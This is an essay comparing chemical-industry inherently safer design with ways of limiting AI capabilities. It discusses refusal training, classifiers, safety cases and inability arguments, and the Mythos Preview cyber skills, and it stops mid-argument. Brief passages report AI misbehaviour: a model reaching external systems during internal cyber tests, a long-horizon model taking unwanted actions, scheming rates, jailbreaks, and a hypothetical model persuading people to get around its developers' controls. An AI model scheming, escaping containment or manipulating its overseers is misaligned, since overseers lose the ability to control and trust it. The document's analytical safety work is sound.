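# Removing Hazards or Guarding Them: Inherently Safer Design as a Model for Limiting AI Capabilities

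## Removing hazards versus guarding them in chemical plants

Inherently safer design is an engineering approach in which designers try to remove or reduce a hazard before adding equipment and procedures to contain it. Chemical engineers developed the idea in the 1970s after several serious plant accidents, though people had long applied it without naming it. The engineers' association AIChE gives the example of villagers who avoid floods by building on high ground instead of building beside the river and relying on dikes and walls. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can build a system that has a dangerous ability and add safeguards, or they can try to build one that lacks the ability. Whether the engineers' preference applies to AI depends on exactly what they prefer and why.

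A hazard is a property or thing that can cause harm. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives the toxicity of chlorine gas and the energy in a cylinder of compressed air as examples. Hendershot, who was a process safety specialist at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, stresses that a hazard belongs to the material or the conditions of its use, so removing it requires changing one or the other. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard, given the safeguards in place. Good alarms and well-trained staff may make the risk from a tank of chlorine very low, but they don't reduce the hazard.

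### What a plant does not have cannot leak

In June 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Each pass through the process converted only a little of it, so most was recirculated many times, getting what Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, calls "free rides". The plant therefore held a large stock of hot liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point, which would turn to vapour and spray if it leaked.

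In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak", which he published the next year. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), he challenged the habit of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material and questioned the need for high temperatures and pressures. He thought engineers should try to eliminate a hazard where feasible before turning to systems for managing it.

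Kletz's claim was more modest than the slogan. In a passage of the 1978 article that Hendershot quotes at length in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), Kletz rejects any ban on plants with large inventories of dangerous material on site. He expected alternatives to take time and often to prove impossible, and he was confident that good design and operation could control large inventories where a plant needed them. He objected that designers had given the size of the inventory "no conscious thought". They took whatever amount the process required and then worked out how to contain it.

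The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, covers both eliminating hazards and reducing them. A "first order" design eliminates a hazard. A "second order" design reduces the hazard's size, or makes an accident less likely, through the equipment itself and without add-on safety devices. Making TNT in continuous reactors that hold a few gallons, instead of in batches of thousands of gallons, is second order because the TNT is just as explosive but there is much less of it in one place.

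### Four ways to do it

Engineers usually sort the methods under four verbs: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Hendershot has examples of each.

Minimizing means keeping less of the dangerous material. A European company used phosgene, a toxic gas, to make fine chemicals, and stored many tons of it between two processes. It replaced the storage with a continuous unit that starts up when the second process needs phosgene and feeds the gas directly to it.

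Substitution means using a less dangerous material or a different reaction. For many years manufacturers made acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, using acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, each of which is flammable, toxic or corrosive. Most production now starts from propylene. Propylene is also flammable, so Hendershot calls the newer route inherently safer rather than inherently safe.

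Engineers who moderate a hazard keep the substance but use it in a milder form or under milder conditions. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution of ammonia in water. This cut the distance a dangerous cloud from a leak could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak.

Simplifying a plant removes complications that give people chances to make mistakes. One manufacturer of methyl acetate, a solvent, cut its major pieces of equipment from ten to three by running the reaction and the distillation in the same column. Simplification fits the definition less well than the other principles because the hazardous material is still there. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, writes that simplification lowers the likelihood of harm, whereas substituting, minimizing and moderating lower its severity.

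### The hierarchy of controls

Process safety engineers put removing a hazard at the top of the hierarchy of controls. It is followed by passive safeguards, which work without having to be activated; active safeguards, which detect a problem and respond to it; and procedural safeguards, which depend on people following instructions.

When two chemicals react in a large stirred vessel and produce heat faster than the vessel loses it, the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces heat even faster. This is a runaway reaction. The main danger may be pressure rather than temperature. *Reaction / Product testing*, from the British safety regulator HSE, explains that the pressure can burst the vessel. The risk is greater in large vessels because heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, while cooling grows only with the surface area. A reactor ten times as wide and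 of the same shape generates a thousand times the heat but has only a hundred times the surface through which to lose it. A reaction that is safe in the laboratory can therefore run away in the plant.

The inherent measure is to change how the reactants are combined. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004) warns against loading everything at the start, because the vessel then holds all the chemical energy at once. It is safer to run the reaction at a temperature where it is very fast and feed in one ingredient gradually, so that each portion reacts almost as it arrives. If the cooling fails, the operator stops the feed, and little unreacted material remains to drive a runaway. A narrow feed pipe physically limits how quickly anyone can add more.

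With a passive measure, a runaway reaction can still happen, but the equipment is built to withstand it. In Hendershot's example, the worst runaway produces a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch, and the vessel can withstand 200. This protection doesn't depend on a sensor detecting the runaway or a valve moving.

An active measure is an interlock that automatically shuts off the steam heating when the temperature climbs too high. The sensor, the control logic and the valve must all work when needed. The procedural measure is to train the operator to shut off the feeds and cool the reactor fully if the temperature passes 75°C. This depends on the operator watching the temperature, believing the reading and acting in time.

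Hendershot says that this order of reliability usually holds, but not always, and the boundaries between the levels are loose. He classes the strong vessel as passive because the pressure still arises. Ellis classes much the same measure, a vessel with walls thick enough for the highest credible pressure, as elimination. Hendershot writes in CEP that the label does not matter if the design is good. That seems right for a steel vessel with a known rating, but less obviously right when people borrow the label for another technology, because they are likely to trust a measure more once they think of it as inherent.

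### Why engineers prefer removal

Safeguards can fail, people can bypass them, and they decay. The handbook *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* connects Kletz's argument to the growth of chemical plants: larger plants could do more damage, the public expected more safety, and the safety systems required were becoming complicated and expensive. Engineers can make such systems very reliable but not perfect, and there is always some chance that they all fail together. The plant's owner also has to pay for maintenance and training for as long as the plant runs.

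Kletz uses fire as an example. A water spray is an active safeguard, so someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive and doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. A material that does not burn avoids these problems. Ellis adds that companies with many layers of protection grow complacent and let the layers erode, citing the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, where several control systems failed.

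Cutting the inventory has a second advantage. Safeguards lower the probability of the worst accident, but a smaller inventory also limits how bad that accident can be, as the National Research Council points out, because a plant cannot release more than it holds. That limit holds even if every estimate of the safeguards' reliability is wrong.

Those estimates can be wrong for a long time before anyone finds out. Hendershot describes a plant where, for more than twenty years, operators followed the standard procedure and left a heated pipe full of waste liquid after each transfer. One Saturday morning, when the building happened to be empty, the pipe burst. Investigators traced the rupture to a decomposition reaction that nobody had known about. It needed enough water in the waste, a completely closed pipe and a broken steam regulator at the same time, a combination so rare that the hazard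 had gone unnoticed.

A company that removes a hazardous material can bring it back, but someone has to decide to do so and have it delivered. A guard can fail without any such decision, for example when a valve sticks.

### What engineers do not claim

The Center for Chemical Process Safety accepts the phrase "inherently safer" only as a comparison between two technologies for a specified hazard, location and affected population. Its example is a plant that can receive a toxic gas in ten one-ton cylinders or one ten-ton truckload. The cylinders are safer for people who live a few miles away, because the largest possible release is smaller. But the truck is safer for the operators, who would have to connect and disconnect it only once instead of doing so for ten cylinders.

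Substitution can also introduce an unexpected hazard. In the 1930s chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants, and engineers took decades to learn that the replacements could harm the environment. Risk shifting means lowering one risk in a way that raises another or moves the risk to other people. The National Research Council describes a case in which the original hazard moves. A plant installs a smaller storage tank, can no longer take deliveries by rail, and switches to trucks that carry about a tenth as much. The plant then keeps less of the chemical on site, but more of it travels by road, where a spill may happen far from anyone who knows the chemical well. Engineers have not agreed on how to measure inherent safety, partly because such comparisons involve weighing different kinds of harm.

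They also do not expect removing hazards to be enough. After the pipe burst, the company kept water, which the reaction needed, out of its vessels wherever it could. It could not do so everywhere, so it also installed interlocks and larger pressure-relief devices and told operators to drain heated lines after use. Engineers call such safeguards layers of protection, each meant to stop an accident if the others fail, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety expects every plant to need some. Keeping water out also meant that the company had to dispose of water-containing streams it used to recycle.

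Removing a hazard costs least early in the design, when, as Ellis puts it, the plant exists only on paper, and nobody has yet bought equipment or promised customers a product made in a particular way. Changes are still possible later, and Hendershot insists that it is never too late to look for them, but the options narrow and the cost rises. Even a design that saves money may not be adopted. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating unit that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, but very few companies installed it. Distillation was a small part of a project's budget, and managers did not want to risk delaying the whole plant for a small percentage saving.

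### The AI terms

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which in current systems are billions of numbers or more. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, it adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting a huge body of general text. Knowledge of chemistry helps to predict text about chemistry, so the model acquires some whether or not anyone wanted it to. In fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage, developers continue the training on selected material to adapt the model, for instance to answer questions helpfully. A model's capability is what it can do when someone draws it out fully, which may be more than it tends to do in ordinary use.

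Many developers keep a model's weights on their own computers and let customers send requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens requests or answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. People have to worry about what an agent does as well as what it tells them.

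Refusal training and classifiers leave the capability in the model, so they look like safeguards in the engineers' sense. It is harder to say what in AI would correspond to taking the material off the site. Phosgene has a location, a quantity and a supplier, and a manager can see that the tank is empty, but a capability lies somewhere among billions of parameters that nobody set by hand.

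## Applying the four design principles to AI systems

An early attempt to apply inherently safer design to AI dealt with models' mistakes and did not cover dangerous knowledge. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) explained the idea with an airship, whose designers can leave out the hydrogen instead of adding apparatus to stop it igniting. In machine learning, he worried about the hazard of patterns in the training data that don't hold where people later use the model.

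Suppose a bank trains a model on its old records to predict who will repay a loan. One branch had a strict manager, so its customers repaid more often, and the model learns to favour anyone who applies there. When the manager leaves, the predictions go wrong, and if the model is very complex, nobody can see why. Varshney proposed two remedies. The bank could use a model simple enough for people to read, so that someone could notice the branch rule and delete it. It could also leave out variables that do not cause repayment. He accepted that this might reduce accuracy on data like the old records, in return for fewer surprises when conditions change. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that explaining a complex model after the fact doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses.

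These remedies correct a model's errors, but in most cases of misuse the model is dangerous because it is accurate. A model that has learned what causes a virus to spread, and has dropped every accidental pattern, is more useful to an attacker than one that hasn't. A general-purpose language model also has no short list of variables to prune, since its input can be any text and its tasks are whatever users ask for.

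Removing a dangerous ability therefore takes other methods. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that designing a system so that "points of hazard do not exist" is better than controlling the risk, and that AI research pays too little attention to this approach. In their view, most work on AI safety tries to improve components, for instance by aligning the model, adding filters or running more benchmarks.

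### The four principles

**Minimize.** A developer can reduce what a model knows. Some harmful projects depend on particular facts, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could filter those facts out of the training data or erase them afterwards. A user who wants them then has to find them elsewhere. The model keeps any dangerous skill that doesn't rest on specific facts. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that gets around its developers' controls by persuading people to help it, and they doubt that anyone could remove such skills without damaging the model's general reasoning. They also class the technique as a control measure. In their version it is one, and the hazard has not really been removed, because the developers keep testing whether the model has relearned the facts and erase them again if it has.

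Tools and permissions are easier to take away. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists methods from other engineering fields that developers could apply to language models, including shrinking the attack surface (the points where an intruder could get in) and leaving gaps between users and sensitive data. An agent with no account on the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, even if someone tricks it into trying, but it can still misuse the accounts it does have.

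The analogy with chemical plants is weakest for limiting the number of copies of a model. Running fewer copies means that fewer agents act at once, and it makes theft less likely because there are fewer places to steal the weights from. But it does little to limit the damage after a theft, because a thief with one copy can make a thousand, whereas a chemical plant cannot release more than it holds.

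**Substitute.** The developer replaces a general model with a narrower one, or with a method that isn't AI. For example, a clinic that only wants to send appointment reminders can use an ordinary program. This removes every ability of the general model that the task doesn't need, but leaves the dangers of the task itself. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a system that sorted people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Although the system could not write malicious code, Dobbe judges that it played a central part in pushing families into debt and out of their homes. Narrow systems can also have "normal accidents", a sociologist's term for failures that arise from how the parts of a complicated system interact. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites work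 by Maas that attributes this to the systems' complexity, opacity and speed, among other things.

Moderating means keeping the model but using it under milder conditions, such as less autonomy, shorter tasks or read-only access to data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows why task length matters. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model trained to work for long periods, and found that the persistence that helps such a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access when it saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding new tests, further alignment work and monitoring. Limiting who uses the model and for how long is moderation in the engineers' sense, though the monitoring is a guard.

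An agent that has to stop and report every ten minutes has less time to go wrong, and an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it. Either agent can still leak what it reads, and a patient user can string short tasks together into a long one. Moderation is also easier to reverse in software than in chemistry, because someone can remove these limits by changing a setting, while a plant that stores a 28 percent ammonia solution can't turn it back into pure ammonia that way.

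**Simplify.** A system with fewer interacting parts has fewer ways for those parts to combine badly. Gutfraind and Bier note that programmers already try to reduce the dependencies between software components. Replacing five small programs with one large model simplifies only the system's diagram. Kroll and colleagues warn that such a model just folds a vast array of components, inputs and human decisions into a single box. Even a system that is simpler overall keeps any dangerous knowledge its model had.

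### Where the system ends

Suppose a company removes web access from its customer-service agent. The product can no longer attack other people's websites, but the model's weights have not changed, so the hazard returns if anyone connects them to a browser. The change therefore makes the system inherently safer only if "the system" means the product rather than the weights.

Definitions of a hazard differ in the same way. Hendershot locates the hazard in the material, which for AI suggests the weights. Dobbe follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are bad enough. By her definition, a skilled model with no route to the outside world is not necessarily in a hazardous state. Dobbe recommends drawing the system's boundary to include the conditions that contribute to accidents and that designers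 can partly control. He gives the example of crime-prediction software. Developers who treat the model as the whole system may remove its measurable bias, but they will miss that if police already over-patrol certain neighbourhoods, the extra arrests there will produce data that brings the bias back.

For misuse, the choice depends mostly on who can obtain the model's weights. Removing the browser from the product helps prevent misuse only if the developer keeps the weights secure. If the developer publishes them, users can add a browser themselves.

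How the developer removes web access also matters. "No web access" often means that the computer has a network connection but other software blocks the model from using it. That software is a guard, and it can fail. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions on its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests. Physically disconnecting those systems from the network would have been closer to Kletz's idea of removing the hazard.

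A designer can tell whether a hazard has been removed or only guarded by imagining every monitor and filter switched off and asking what the system could still do. If it could do the harmful thing, the filters were only containing the hazard. The test is worth applying both to the product as users receive it and to the weights in the hands of someone who can retrain them and add tools. The customer-service agent does well when the test is applied to the product but badly when it is applied to the weights.

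### A laboratory's biology assistant

A hypothetical laboratory wants an AI assistant for its biologists. The first version it considers is a general-purpose model that reads the literature, plans experiments, edits the laboratory's records, orders DNA from a supplier and runs a pipetting robot. Its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and a classifier screens its answers. The laboratory worries about two hazards. Someone might use the assistant to learn how to make a dangerous pathogen, and the assistant might make a serious mistake on its own, such as overwriting a year of records.

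| Principle | Change to the assistant | What shrinks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize | The developer trains the model without detailed material on dangerous pathogens, and the laboratory gives it no ordering account | Pathogen details it could supply from memory; orders it could place | General laboratory skill; papers that a user pastes in |
| Substitute | The laboratory uses a narrow model that predicts whether a protein is stable, and an ordinary program for scheduling | Broad advice on obtaining, growing and handling a pathogen | Protein predictions that a misuser might also want |
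| Moderate | The assistant can read the records but not edit them, plans one experiment at a time, and leaves staff to start the robot | Overwritten records; long chains of unnoticed error | Dangerous written advice; staff who approve plans without reading them |
| Simplify | One planning tool and one database replace several agents that pass instructions to each other | Errors that arise in the handovers | Everything the planning tool knows |

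Moderating and simplifying help a good deal with mistakes but hardly reduce misuse, because an assistant with read-only access can still write instructions for making a pathogen, and the text is all that a malicious user needs from it. Minimizing and substituting do reduce the misuse hazard, but they can remove knowledge that the biologists need. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to make vaccines may find the filtered assistant useless.

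If the classifier were off, the original assistant could still order DNA and run the robot, and only its training to refuse would keep it from telling a user what it knows about pathogens. An assistant with all four changes would have no account for ordering DNA, no control of the robot, and much less knowledge of pathogens. If the laboratory had changed only the assistant's access and still rented the same general model, the hazard would be smaller at the laboratory but unchanged wherever other customers, or anyone who stole the weights, used the model.

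### Whether alignment training removes a hazard

The filters-off test doesn't apply neatly to refusal training, because its effects are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge and can't be switched off like a separate program. Refusal training is one kind of alignment training, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

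Training a model to refuse requests changes what it tends to do much more than what it can do. Jailbreaks work because the model can still produce the answer, and a user finds wording that gets it to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) puts eliminating hazards ahead of reducing risk, and mentions the jailbreaks that remain after RLHF as a sign that elimination may not always be possible. It sketches how a developer might handle a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The knowledge comes from the pretraining data, which the paper considers too large to clean completely. RLHF then lowers the risk, further training lowers it again, and the developer has to decide whether to accept what is left. The paper does not test its claim about pretraining data, and the case for removal largely depends on whether that claim is true.

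A reasonable counterargument is that whether a measure removes a hazard depends on which hazard one names, and for some dangers the hazard is the model's tendencies. If developers fear that an agent will deceive them on its own initiative, training away the inclination to deceive would remove that hazard, even if the agent still knew how to deceive. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reduced scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They count this as risk reduction, and I think they are right.

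A good safeguard produces a lower rate, which testers can measure only in situations they think to set up. Clymer and colleagues point out that conditions in use may differ from those in the tests and may include rare inputs that nobody sampled.

For misuse, alignment training looks more like the thick-walled reactor vessel, because it is built in and nobody has to activate it. But engineers know how much pressure the vessel can take, whereas developers have to attack a model to find out how well its refusals hold up. Calling the training "inherent" would invite more trust than such testing justifies. Some safety arguments don't rely on alignment training at all. The one examined in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) assumes that the AI is misaligned.

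### Inability arguments

The closest counterpart to inherent safety in AI practice is the inability argument. It forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues divide these arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Classifiers and monitoring fall under control, and refusal training falls under trustworthiness. Only inability resembles inherent safety, because the system lacks the dangerous capability, much as an empty tank lacks the dangerous chemical.

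Under the paper's strict standard for inability, a model must be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. This is the filters-off test applied to the weights. To show that a model meets the standard, testers first work out how people or the model itself could cause the catastrophe. Having the model build a real weapon would be too dangerous, so the testers devise safer proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. One of the paper's examples is scoring above 50 percent on questions related to bioweapon development. The model has to fail even after the testers fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task, because it may be able to do more than it shows at first. The developer also has to argue that the testers were about as resourceful as real attackers and that nobody will add the missing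 ability later.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to enable harmful cyberattacks. They start with the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, the developer has to show that the model does not raise a technical novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure, using hacking exercises as proxy tasks. They add that the case for an open-weight model has to look further ahead, since the developer can't take the model offline if the argument turns out to be wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries.

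An argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities can fail if the list of dangers has a gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes an argument that a model could not cause harm by scheming because it lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation. Nobody had shown that every route to harm required those two abilities. The full safety case fixed this by examining the routes separately and adding controls, so it no longer relied on inability alone. Testing also has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that very high confidence requires engineers to thoroughly understand how the system works inside, as well as test it. Clymer and colleagues' answer to this is a wide margin of safety, meaning that the model fails even much easier versions of the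 task.

Inability also differs from inherently safer design because it usually isn't a design decision. A plant manager decides not to stock phosgene, whereas an AI developer usually trains the most capable model it can and then checks what the model can't do. An inability that nobody designed can disappear with the next, larger model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that rest on such discoveries. They draw a comparison with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

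Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments strong as evidence but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers still relied largely on inability to show that their models were safe. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a response built on monitoring, alignment and containment. The company also kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. All of these measures are guards. Once models are this capable, a developer can claim inability only by deliberately keeping a particular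 capability out of the model.

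## When the hazard is the product itself

A developer can leave a capability out of a model only if customers still want what remains. Chemical engineers face the same constraint. Their best-known successes in removing hazards involve hazards that the customer never sees, and they have far fewer options when the hazard is what the customer is paying for. If most dangerous AI capabilities are also what customers are paying for, removing them will rarely be practical.

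### Bhopal and gasoline

A process hazard arises only in making something, while a product hazard belongs to the thing sold. According to IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database*, the plant at Bhopal made the insecticide carbaryl by reacting methylamine with phosgene to make methyl isocyanate (MIC), then reacting the MIC with 1-naphthol. MIC, a toxic liquid that evaporates easily, was a process hazard because farmers wanted the insecticide and had no use for MIC.

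The plant nevertheless kept a large stock of it. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank and reacted with the MIC, which grew hotter and hotter. The National Research Council describes the state of the safeguards: the plant had moved the tank's refrigeration to another area, the scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was not running, and the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service because of corroded pipes. The water curtain was too small for a release of that size. More than 40 tons escaped. Close to 3,800 people reportedly died immediately, and by some estimates up to 200,000 more suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

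Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* argues that the disaster would not have happened if the managers had known and followed the advice that came out of Flixborough, which was to hold smaller amounts of hazardous material. One alternative was to make the insecticide without MIC, as a sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, had done until 1978. That route still needed phosgene, so it avoided only one of the two toxic intermediates. In 1985 the chemical company DuPont, which had been buying MIC, began making its own in Texas and turning it into the final product almost instantly, so it had none to store. Process hazards are the easiest to eliminate because customers don't care which route a manufacturer takes.

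Whether a hazard counts as process or product depends partly on whose product we mean. The Institute plant also sold MIC to other manufacturers, and for them MIC was the product. The National Research Council reports that after those manufacturers stopped needing it, a later owner cut the plant's MIC capacity by more than 80 percent. The pesticides made at the plant were also poisons. When the US Environmental Protection Agency decided in 2009 to ban one of them, carbofuran, making it by a different reaction would not have helped, and the plant's owner stopped making it.

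Engineers usually use gasoline as their example of a product hazard. Hendershot writes in CEP that it is hard to imagine a way to make gasoline that eliminates the fire hazard. A refinery can hold less of it at a time, but car engines have to burn it. As Citterio (2016) points out in a university lecture, a substitute would also have to store a lot of energy in a small space, so much of the danger would probably remain.

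Explosives are closer to misuse. Hendershot counts dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in 1867, as an example of moderation, because an inert carrier absorbs the nitroglycerine and makes it safer to handle. This protects miners from accidents, but it doesn't protect anyone from bombers, who also benefit from an explosive that is safer to carry.

Some hazards in a product are incidental, however. Solvent-based paint is still flammable and toxic when customers take it home, but they buy it for the colour, which water-based paint provides without the solvent. So whether people are paying for the dangerous property matters more than whether the hazard is in the product.

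### The argument from general competence

Some AI dangers are process hazards, as when an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal tests. A dangerous capability in a finished model is a product hazard, because customers get it along with the model's other capabilities. The objection to removing it is that customers buy general competence, the ability to read, reason, write and program for any task, and harmful tasks draw on the same competence. On this view, a developer who removes what makes a general-purpose model dangerous also removes what makes it worth buying, just as making gasoline nonflammable would make it useless as fuel.

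The first step is true of skills but much less true of knowledge. A law firm and a game studio may use the same model, and both need it to follow instructions and reason well. The law firm also needs it to know case law, and the studio needs it to know graphics software. Neither is likely to ask how to grow a virus. The developer sells skills that nearly every customer uses, plus a huge stock of knowledge of which each customer uses a small part. Few customers would notice if the model lacked knowledge that hardly any of them use.

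### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from

The best evidence for the second step comes from computer security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released at first only to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It says the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

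One of the flaws it found, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, makes this account easy to believe. When OpenBSD sends data, the receiving computer reports which stretches of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could report a start about two billion bytes away from any real one. The code compared positions by subtracting them, and at that distance the result no longer fitted into 32 bits and came out with the wrong sign. The start then appeared to be both before the gap and after the last byte already reported, which should be impossible. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. To find the flaw, the model had to read ordinary code, notice a missing check and follow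 the arithmetic, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug.

The model also could not have memorised the flaw, because nobody knew about it. Leaving published flaws out of the training data would not have hidden this one, although a model trained on less security material might have been worse at searching for it.

The improvement was sudden. In one experiment, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Anthropic's system card, its report on tests of the model, also describes a large jump on many other benchmarks, which fits the idea of a general cause. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, confirms a step up over earlier models, with the clearest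 gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Ordinary customers also want models that can complete long tasks.

"Not explicitly trained" leaves open how much the model learned from text about hacking in its pretraining data, and none of this evidence comes from an experiment that tested it. To find out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models on different amounts of that text and compare the exploits they write.

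There is also evidence that cyber skill consists of separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It saw no such clear jump in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, said Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

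Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but nearly useless at exploiting them. This is evidence that defence and attack are not a single skill, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could separate them on purpose. Nobody has shown that the gap was deliberate, and it closed with the next big general improvement.

Exploits are also useful to defenders. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A developer who managed to remove this ability would leave defenders with more false alarms to check by hand.

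### Facts are easier to separate than skills

The third step, that removing the hazard removes the product, would follow if harmful and useful tasks required exactly the same competence. How much they overlap varies, because most harmful projects need some specific knowledge as well as general skills.

With software there is little knowledge to withhold, because the particulars are in the code that the user gives the model. Dangerous biology depends more on facts that someone had to establish by experiment, such as which changes make a certain virus spread more easily or how to keep it alive in storage. A model can't reliably work these out by reasoning, so it has to have read them or something close to them. Few customers ever need them. A better programmer is usually better at finding flaws too, but a model can improve at most of biology without learning how to handle one particular pathogen.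 Like the solvent in paint, such knowledge can be left out while the product stays useful to most customers.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject this for biology too. They say that information on creating pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions that arise along the way are about synthetic biology in general, so to be sure that a model could not help a bioterrorist, its developer would have to make it refuse to help with any bioengineering.

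That conclusion depends on the words "to be sure". Engineers count a smaller hazard as inherently safer even if some of it remains, and a model with general laboratory knowledge but no details of dangerous pathogens would leave an attacker with more to find out. How much this helps depends on whether missing information or a lack of practical skill holds attackers back more. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that practical skill is the obstacle, removing the information achieves little. But most customers would also lose little, so this argument about biology questions the benefit of removal without showing that the product would suffer.

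### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model is never shown. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They think the defences belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

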